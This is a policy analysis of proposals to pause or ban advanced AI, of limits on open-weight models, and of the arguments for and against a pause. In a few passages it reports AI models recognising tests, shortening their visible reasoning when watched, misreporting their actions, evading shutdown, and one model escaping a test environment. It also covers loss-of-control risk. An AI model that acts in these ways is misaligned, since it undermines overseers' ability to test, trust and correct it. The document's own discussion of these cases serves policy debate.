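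On 4 August White House officials told AI companies that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would not be subject to testing under the new voluntary programme. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called the decision a setback for Amodei. The programme therefore covers only models that a developer can still correct or withdraw. CAISI can still test an open model after its release, but by then anyone can download it.

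### Bans on Chinese models

Officials and lawmakers kept looking for narrower measures in the autumn. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published 12 recommendations, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration was considering a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from the same month, reports that officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

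The CNAS researcher proposes a stronger version in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The government would test Chinese models, publish the results, write standards, and only then restrict models that didn't meet them. It could use the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology to stop American companies from hosting those models. There is precedent for banning both a single company's products and a whole category of technology. The department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024 and Chinese technology for internet-connected cars in 2025.

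Most of the evidence for such bans concerns harm to the people who use the models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. That is a good reason to keep R1 out of a power station's software, but it has little to do with engineered pandemics or loss of control, and a criminal can ignore the ban. A hosting ban would do more against misuse because K3 needs so much hardware to run, although hosts in other countries could still offer it.

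### China's draft and a line no open model may cross

The strictest official proposal came from China, where two ministries published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. Weights that are already public would be exempt.

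The draft would also ban companies from exporting some technologies outright. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include AI that is highly capable of generating and running malicious code, escaping from sandboxes and copying itself. For such models, the ban would be close to the capability limit that some safety advocates want.

China's planned export controls may prove much weaker in practice. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source technology would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Colville asks whether the rules will amount to more than extra paperwork. The Commerce Ministry cited misuse and human control over AI as its reasons, but according to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The exemption for public weights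 also gives companies a reason to publish weights before the rules become final.

In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) anticipated something like this, describing a plan to release basic capabilities freely, review frontier ones for security, and keep the most sensitive models inside China. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* also treats the October draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights.

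K3 is a useful test of where to draw a line:

| Rule | What it covers | Status | Effect on K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably none |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Withdrawn | None |
| China's draft | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Proposed in October 2026 | Exempt because already public, but a successor of the same size would need a licence |

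ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a limit of 10²⁶ would have missed K3, the model that alarmed Washington. A limit of 2 trillion parameters would cover K3, but developers could avoid it by making their models slightly smaller. A limit based on measured abilities would match the danger more closely, but it would require tests good enough to justify stopping a release.

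### Where the advocates stand

Groups that campaign for a pause or a ban mainly target development, because a model can escape control before anyone publishes it. The halt that PauseAI wants, MIRI's proposed treaty and the superintelligence bans that ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute support would also prevent the most capable open releases, since developers could not train those models. These measures would do much less about open models that already exist.

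The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute supported it. In 2024 all three were therefore willing to stop developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, without opposing open models in general. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further in 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy*, his paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares the most capable models to materials for weapons of mass destruction and argues that states should keep the weights away from terrorists. Encode instead went on to co-sponsor SB 53, which requires disclosure.

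Other organisations defend open weights on safety grounds. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, was one of the first 25 signatories of the July letter. In 2023 it organised a joint statement whose signatories argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models along with their training data, also signed the letter. Its researchers helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*, the study on filtering dangerous biology out of training data, which is one of the few safeguards designed to keep working after a model's weights are published.

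Özcan and colleagues respect this tradition but point out that projects like EleutherAI's typically lack a formal process for deciding what to release. Publishing the training data along with the weights can also make it easier to retrain a model for harmful uses. EleutherAI's approach has worked well for small research models, but it offers less guidance on handling a model like K3, whose developer didn't publish the training data and may never have filtered it.

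### Do limits mainly protect closed developers?

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a motive, since cheap open models put pressure on their prices. But supporters of open models have commercial motives too. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to such models through their cloud services.

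The strength of the accusation depends on who would gain from a particular rule. A ban on Chinese models would remove cheap competitors without stopping criminals, so the accusation is credible there, as Amodei partly concedes. It is weaker against mandatory tests that apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt small developers, though even these could favour incumbents if the companies ran the tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a regulator that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews, which seems more open to industry capture than tests by a government agency.

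### Can limits work when foreign weights are public?

If the United States alone restricted publication, people could still download Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models are already the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. A US-only limit might therefore weaken American open models without reducing misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls and paying more attention to the companies that provide access to models.

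This objection holds for weights that are already published, but it applies less to the next generation of models, which only a few developers in a few countries can train. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and that it evidently did not consider the risk of K3 unacceptable. The October draft suggests that Beijing's view may be changing. The two governments wouldn't need much trust to act in parallel, because each can see whether the other's companies have published a model's weights. Secret transfers would be harder to detect, but they would reach far fewer people.

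### Free expression and research

Limits on publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the US government to stop people publishing. A similar question arose over encryption in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that a mathematician's encryption code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than code, which programmers write to express ideas to one another, because software generates the weights and nobody can read them in the same way.

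Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When American courts have allowed officials to review films before release, they have required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Similar rules for weights would stop an agency from blocking a model by never answering. They would also force the agency to explain which danger justified a refusal, an explanation that was not given in public with the secret letter to Anthropic.

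The harm to research is more certain. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Verified access and sandboxes would help, but if developers chose who got access, they could turn away the critics most likely to find faults. An independent body could decide instead, as research councils do for other scarce equipment. Scientists still couldn't download a model and try something nobody had approved, which is how outsiders discovered many of the weaknesses that safety researchers now study.

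## What would a pause or ban stop, and for how long?

The shortest pause that safety advocates have proposed would last six months, and the strictest ban would be permanent. Some proposals would stop the largest training runs, while others would stop systems with particular abilities or the use of AI to build AI. The most detailed American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop all three.

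### Two calls in March 2023

The demand for a pause became widely known through an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't agree quickly. Three years later, Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the passage in a bill it drafted for Senator Sanders.

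The signatories wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They didn't define "more powerful", which could mean more training compute or better performance. The two have since diverged. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training efficiency triples every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in autumn 2026 with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A limit set at GPT-4's compute would therefore now allow models far better than GPT-4.

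Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI didn't sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In an article for Time later that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have considered an exception for systems trained only on problems in biology, but was willing to drop it if it complicated the ban. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved, which deals with the efficiency problem better than a fixed ceiling does. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

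### Later proposals

PauseAI kept the letter's GPT-4 threshold but dropped its six-month limit. It proposes a treaty and an international agency that would allow developers to train general-purpose systems stronger than GPT-4 only once they could guarantee safety. Anyone can now download a model that outperforms GPT-4, so a pause at that threshold would stop ordinary product development at many companies as well as work at the frontier.

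*A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI published in October 2024, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while governments set up institutions that can manage it and scientists learn how to control it. The plan would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment their developers put them in. Regulators would license large training runs and data centres according to their computing power.

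The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The signatories describe superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so no AI available today would qualify. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, repeated the two conditions in early 2026 in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and called on Britain to lead talks on an international agreement.

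MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 has the strictest numerical limits. (MIRI proposed another draft in May 2026.) Developers could train models freely up to 10²² FLOP, under monitoring up to 10²⁴, and not at all above that. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³ FLOP. *Thomson* used more than twice that on continued pre-training and about twice that on reinforcement learning, so each stage would have broken the rule. People could still use existing models that were safe.

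The agreement would also require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to place it under monitoring. This low limit follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster would therefore need years to complete a forbidden run. Better training methods would weaken this protection, so the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

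At a New York conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and could use the time to make those models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure.

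Sanders had tried a different approach in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. This would limit the growth of computing power but not what companies do with the chips they already have. A laboratory could still train a stronger model in an existing data centre, but a company could not build a new one, even if only to run old models for more customers.

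| Proposal | What stops | Where the line is | How long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of stronger systems | GPT-4 | At least six months | Time | Companies, or governments if companies refuse |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs worldwide | A falling limit on compute | Indefinitely | No stated condition | States, by force if necessary |
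| PauseAI | Training of stronger general-purpose systems | GPT-4 | Indefinitely | Safety and democratic control | An international agency |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, systems that can escape | Abilities and activities, with licences based on compute | 20 years | Time, which governments use to prepare | Regulators |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Outperforming all humans at almost everything | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
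| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Large training runs and related research | 10²⁴ FLOP | Indefinitely | Development becoming safe | States, led by the US and China |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Construction of data centres | New buildings | Indefinitely | A law on AI safeguards | US government |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | Abilities | Permanently | Only a new law | A new US department |
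| Sanders and Casar's pause, September 2026 | Development of advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations | Indefinitely | A working department with safety rules | US government |
| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The biggest training runs, except for narrow models | No figure given | Indefinitely | No stated condition | Not specified |

Most of these proposals have no end date, so their length depends on the condition for ending them and on who decides whether it has been met. The Statement leaves both open. It doesn't specify how many experts would have to agree for a consensus, or how to measure public support. The prohibition could last as long as a permanent ban, but it differs in principle because its supporters accept that people may one day build superintelligence.

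A fixed date is much easier to check, but it may have little to do with the danger. Nobody in 2023 could know whether six months would be enough to write good safety rules, and nobody knows now whether 20 years would be enough to learn how to control a superintelligence.

### What the Sanders and Casar bill would do

The bill (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause work on less capable but still advanced systems, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the pause in the House version. An advanced system is generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same number as in the EU AI Act. The bill counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by switching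 to whole-number arithmetic. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released. Systems already on sale could apparently stay on sale. The ban on modification conflicts with what Hendrycks wants companies to do during a pause. Developers often fix a model's weaknesses by training it further. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, they would have to leave some known faults in place or rely on external filters.

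The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. It has no deadline, so its length would depend on the executive branch. A president who wanted the pause to end could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. A president who disliked the department and left it unstaffed would prolong the pause, even though he would probably dislike the pause more.

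A permanent permit system would follow, under which developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would also need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. California and New York require no such approval. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it unusable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

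The permanent ban would apply to superintelligence and to systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, a Hong Kong news report, lists several of these characteristics:

- evading shutdown commands
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- recursive self-improvement

Roll Call adds the ability to deceive humans. Nobody could develop, deploy, possess or fund a prohibited system.

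Casar has particularly emphasized recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes this as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Casar speaks of AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". Read literally, neither description would cover an AI system that designed and ran thousands of experiments if one engineer approved the results, because a human would still have taken part. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would cover that case, but it would also forbid a programmer from asking a chatbot to correct a line of training code. The department would have to choose a rule between these extremes, perhaps by limiting how long a system may work without human review.

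Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets linked to the violation. Company decision-makers, and people acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Other employees could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, though, an AI developer may not learn that a model has a forbidden ability until after training it.

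### Would the bill ban existing models?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. They had not yet released the bill's full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

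This wording could plausibly have covered existing models. A system only had to equal humans, and the summary didn't say whether that meant an average adult or an expert. A "broad range" of tasks is also far fewer than most tasks, and a chatbot that can translate, program and pass law exams arguably covers a broad range already. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and spoke on the same panel as Hendrycks, said today's models already count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Constantin. AGI usually means AI that equals human abilities across most kinds of mental work, which is less than superintelligence. Many people dispute that any current model has reached it, but if Hodak is right, the early definition would have banned products already on sale.

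When they introduced the bill on 23 September, the sponsors described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). A system that only equals humans, or outperforms them in a minority of fields, no longer qualifies. But the sponsors didn't specify which humans AI must exceed. A current model may know more than the average adult about most academic subjects, but it doesn't outperform the leading expert in each of them.

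Both descriptions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, regardless of its general intelligence. The September 3 summary included "undermining" the US government, which could have covered a system that is merely good at spreading propaganda. By September 23, the sponsors mentioned only overthrowing the government.

Another Senate bill, S. 2938, takes a narrower approach. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025 to create a testing programme for advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the bill treats a system as advanced only above 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of superintelligence includes both superhuman performance and the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. A chatbot that knew more than any human but could do nothing without a prompt would be less likely to meet that definition.

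The bill's list of precursors is more likely to cover existing models than its definition of superintelligence is. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but the sponsors' press release supports it on this point. Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Each of these abilities matches an item on the list of precursors. In laboratory tests, models have also made false statements about what they had done, which could count as deceiving humans.

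The effect would depend on the threshold for each trait. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to, so banning every system with that ability would ban most of the industry. The department could instead look for deception that a model begins on its own and keeps up under questioning. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors also expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that companies could repair some models instead of destroying them. Developers would still want to know the thresholds in advance, because they could face 20 years in prison.

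The definition of superintelligence in the 23 September press release therefore probably excludes today's models, but the ban on precursors could cover several of them.

### Compute, capability and activity

Whether a pause or ban would cover a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 depends on how its threshold is defined. Suppose an American company had trained K3, so that US law applied, and had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like the largest Chinese training runs that ChinaTalk describes. That would be twice the Sanders and Casar threshold and 20 times MIRI's limit, but only a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations in S. 2938. It would also be about as much compute as GPT-4 used, so whether the 2023 letter's proposed pause covered K3 would depend on whether "more powerful" meant compute or performance.

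A regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts, when stopping a project costs least. But if training efficiency triples each year, within eight months a developer could train a model as capable as K3 with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

The Sanders and Casar bill applies its compute threshold to the original training run, so a student who fine-tuned a downloaded copy of the open model K3 on a few chips would apparently be modifying an advanced system. The pause could therefore also stop some university research that does not advance the frontier.

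A limit based on capability matches the danger more closely. K3 trailed the best American models in many tests, so it probably wouldn't count as superintelligence under the September 23 definition. It could count as a precursor, though, because it once completed a simulated attack on a company network and, according to Frontier Security, escaped from a test environment. The British and American tests did not cover biology, so they couldn't show whether K3 would help someone design a biological weapon. A regulator can apply a capability limit only after at least some training, so if the limit is on possession, the developer may already be breaking the law when the test result arrives.

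Hendrycks's exception for narrow models has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what a model is for, and a narrow model can still be dangerous. Biological models, such as the one researchers used to generate a virus, take so little compute that a pause on the biggest training runs would miss nearly all of them even without the exception. The ban on precursors could apply to these models whatever their size.

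Whether a ban on an activity applies depends on what people do with a model. If Moonshot's engineers built K3 themselves, a ban on AI building AI wouldn't apply to its development. It would apply later if K3 designed and trained its own successor without them, even if the successor was small and not very capable. The White House claims that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable, which would be a harder case because one AI system would have supplied the training material for another while humans ran the process. Under Casar's description, that would probably be legal.

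A ban on this activity also wouldn't stop people from building a dangerous model by ordinary methods. It would, however, directly target the process many advocates fear most, in which AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise, and it wouldn't require anyone to predict how capable the next model will be. But a regulator can't count this activity from outside as it can count chips, so it would have to know what happens inside a company's research programme.

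## What are the arguments for and against a pause?

Most of today's arguments for and against a pause appeared in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk. The announcement, *Debate series*, credited the Future of Life Institute's letter with drawing attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In the three posts that opened the debate that September, David Manheim explained how a pause might work, Thomas Larsen proposed a specific policy, and Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

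In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) put the burden of proof on advocates of a pause because governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of the essay replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. Many AI researchers think the chance is higher for AI. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* summarises a 2024 survey paper in which the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was 15–20%. These figures are opinions, but they are high enough to make the usual treatment of new technologies a poor guide for AI.

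### Safety methods lag behind capability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't let anyone choose its goals. They add that researchers can't yet read those goals from the weights or reliably correct them, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would win any conflict with people. They conclude that nobody should build one until researchers know far more.

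A weaker version of the argument rests only on the claim that models are improving faster than the methods for making them safe. Dario Amodei made this version in September 2026, when he wrote that developers must slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released that month, support the weaker version. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Researchers also check models by reading the reasoning they write down before they answer, but Astra wrote much less when someone told it that people were reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

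Belrose thought in 2023 that alignment, the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, was going well. Developers had turned language models that were hard to control into helpful assistants by training them on human feedback. She also argued that a neural network is easier to correct than a child or an animal, because developers can see and change every connection in it. Training adjusts the connections that contribute to a bad answer, so she expected it to remove a secret plan to harm people if the model had one.

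However, training can only correct what shows up in training. A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that researchers couldn't distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had learned to behave well in that particular setting. Belrose agreed that the question was whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and thought the evidence from language models was encouraging. Three years later, models follow ordinary instructions much better, which supports her view. But a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, as the commenter feared, and the tests can't rule this out.

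### A catastrophe would be irreversible

Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they would have no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that developers must get the first sufficiently powerful system right, and Soares compares the task to building a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Hunt relies on the same premise, quoting the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects those answers to come too late.

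Belrose accepts that sudden progress would be very dangerous, and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to it. But she expects progress to be gradual if nobody interferes. Each new system would then be only modestly stronger than the last, so developers could correct mistakes and use well-tested models to help align the next ones. As evidence, she cites diminishing returns to training compute, with each further improvement taking a larger multiple of the compute already in use.

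Automated AI research could undermine that expectation by shortening the time between model generations. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats a November report by the testing organisation METR on automation at Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. He thinks avoiding catastrophe may therefore require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. His forecast extrapolates from one company's recent speed, and research could slow down again if experiments or chips become the bottleneck. But if he is roughly right, developers may not get the series of small steps that Belrose's reply depends on.

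### Competition and the need for time

A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so all of them may keep going even if each would prefer a general halt. Advocates conclude that governments have to impose the pause. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed about the competitive pressure but asked only for tools to slow progress later. Hunt also cites Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

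But this argument applies to countries as well. Belrose expects governments to refuse a treaty, or to sign one and cheat, because advanced AI could give them great economic and military power. Hunt answers that countries have agreed to restrict dangerous weapons before. The superpowers signed a nuclear disarmament treaty in the 1980s, and 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He adds that a country that lost control of its own military AI would be among the victims. But the superpowers kept enough nuclear weapons to deter each other, while a pause would require them to stop before either had the most powerful systems. That is harder to agree on unless both governments believe the systems would endanger their owners.

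Competition doesn't entirely rule out one company pausing first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its own capability research and resume if others don't follow.

Advocates also argue that laws and testing agencies take years to develop, while frontier models change within months, so rules arrive after the systems they are meant to govern. Hunt says Britain has regulated powerful technologies early, citing in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Even then, Parliament passed its main law on IVF in 1990, 12 years after the first IVF birth. A pause would give institutions time to catch up. People could keep using current models in the meantime, and Rodriguez says society is nowhere near making the most of them.

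The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to spread concern about AI risk, warns that governments could waste the time gained by a pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that a pause could produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real dangers. If a pause comes too early, people may also decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. This is a good objection to a pause with no plan for using the time, but it is much weaker against proposals that tie the end of the pause to specific rules or tests.

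### Less careful developers could gain

Belrose assumes that any realistic pause would cover only some countries. She expects the researchers least concerned about safety to work remotely for laboratories elsewhere, illegal laboratories to rent chips abroad, and other governments to invest more while they have a chance to get ahead. The most advanced models would then come from less careful developers.

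How much those developers would gain depends on whether they could advance the frontier themselves. Many of them lack chips, and distillation can't take them past the leaders, so a pause by the leaders would also slow the followers. But the followers are close, and if China's best models are only a few months behind, an American pause longer than that could let them take the lead, even if progress then slowed. Belrose's argument is therefore strong against a long pause in the United States alone, but weak against a joint pause by the United States and China, as long as each can detect cheating by the other.

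### Safety research needs strong models

Researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, so stopping development could also stop safety research. Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory instead, and she thinks most of it turned out to be irrelevant or misleading. She expected a pause at the level of GPT-4 to bring back those conditions, because developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well".

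That last premise is out of date. Today's models recognise when they are being tested and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers could spend years of a pause working on these faults. But they could test many of the possible fixes only if the pause let them modify advanced models, which the Sanders and Casar bill would not allow.

Bostrom partly agrees with Belrose. He expects safety research to be most productive after developers build AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. He would move quickly to that point and pause there, usually for months or a few years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if people recognise that point and can stop there. Both could be difficult, since competition would be at its most intense and the system might already be speeding up its own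 development.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a pause and lets developers make a sudden jump when the pause ends. Belrose notes that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. She considers the resulting jump more dangerous than steady progress.

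The size of an overhang depends on what the pause stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used in the largest training runs would normally grow fivefold each year, and that better methods would make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. "Effective compute", which counts both, would then grow fifteenfold each year. If a two-year pause stopped only training, developers could use 225 (15 × 15) times as much effective compute when it ended as when it began. If the stock of chips also stopped growing, they could use 9 (3 × 3) times as much, because only the methods would have improved.

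| What continues during a two-year pause | Calculation | Overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips and research on methods | 5² × 3² | 225 |
| Growth in chips only | 5² | 25 |
| Research, plus cheaper chips at Belrose's rate but no extra spending | 2^0.8 × 3² | About 16 |
| Research only | 3² | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 225 to 16 shows how much the result depends on spending. Most of the assumed growth in compute comes from companies buying more chips, not from better chips. Companies might buy fewer if they couldn't train larger models, though they would still want chips to serve customers. The research premise is also uncertain, because researchers may need the large training runs that the pause would stop to find out whether some new methods work.

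Even with a factor of 225, developers would reach the new level some weeks or months later than they would have without the pause, because they would still have to train the model after it ended. An overhang this large would cancel most of the delay for models at that level, and people would lose the series of weaker models in between. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023), a study for the research group AI Impacts, considers a five-year ban followed by rapid catch-up growth. Safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to adapt.

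Overhang is also a problem mainly if the pause ends all at once. A government could instead let the permitted effective compute rise 15-fold a year from its old level. Models would then improve at the usual speed, two years late. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage this, especially if other countries were catching up. Many proposals limit compute rather than all training, which would also reduce the jump. Under a fixed limit, developers could use better methods immediately, so the 9-fold gain from methods would appear gradually during the pause and only the 25-fold gain from extra chips would build up. Belrose also points out that returns to compute diminish, so a 225-fold increase in effective compute would bring a much less than proportional improvement in a model's performance.

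There is little historical evidence of such jumps. Heninger looked at technologies that depended heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips, and asked whether progress in the input had ever built up and then caused rapid catch-up growth. He concluded that it had not, with small exceptions. Land speed records were a partial case, but the fast growth didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. The US navy grew in a somewhat similar way between the world wars, but other great powers' navies did not, and the international situation probably explains most of the US navy's growth.

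That is some reason to doubt the largest figures, but AI may be different. A reader of the AI Impacts study pointed out that most technologies advance only as fast as people research them, so a better input alone doesn't help much. In AI, compute may be the main constraint, and it will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. A pause that also limits the number of chips would avoid most of the problem, even if the historical question remains unsettled.

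### The cost of delay

About 62 million people die every year. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

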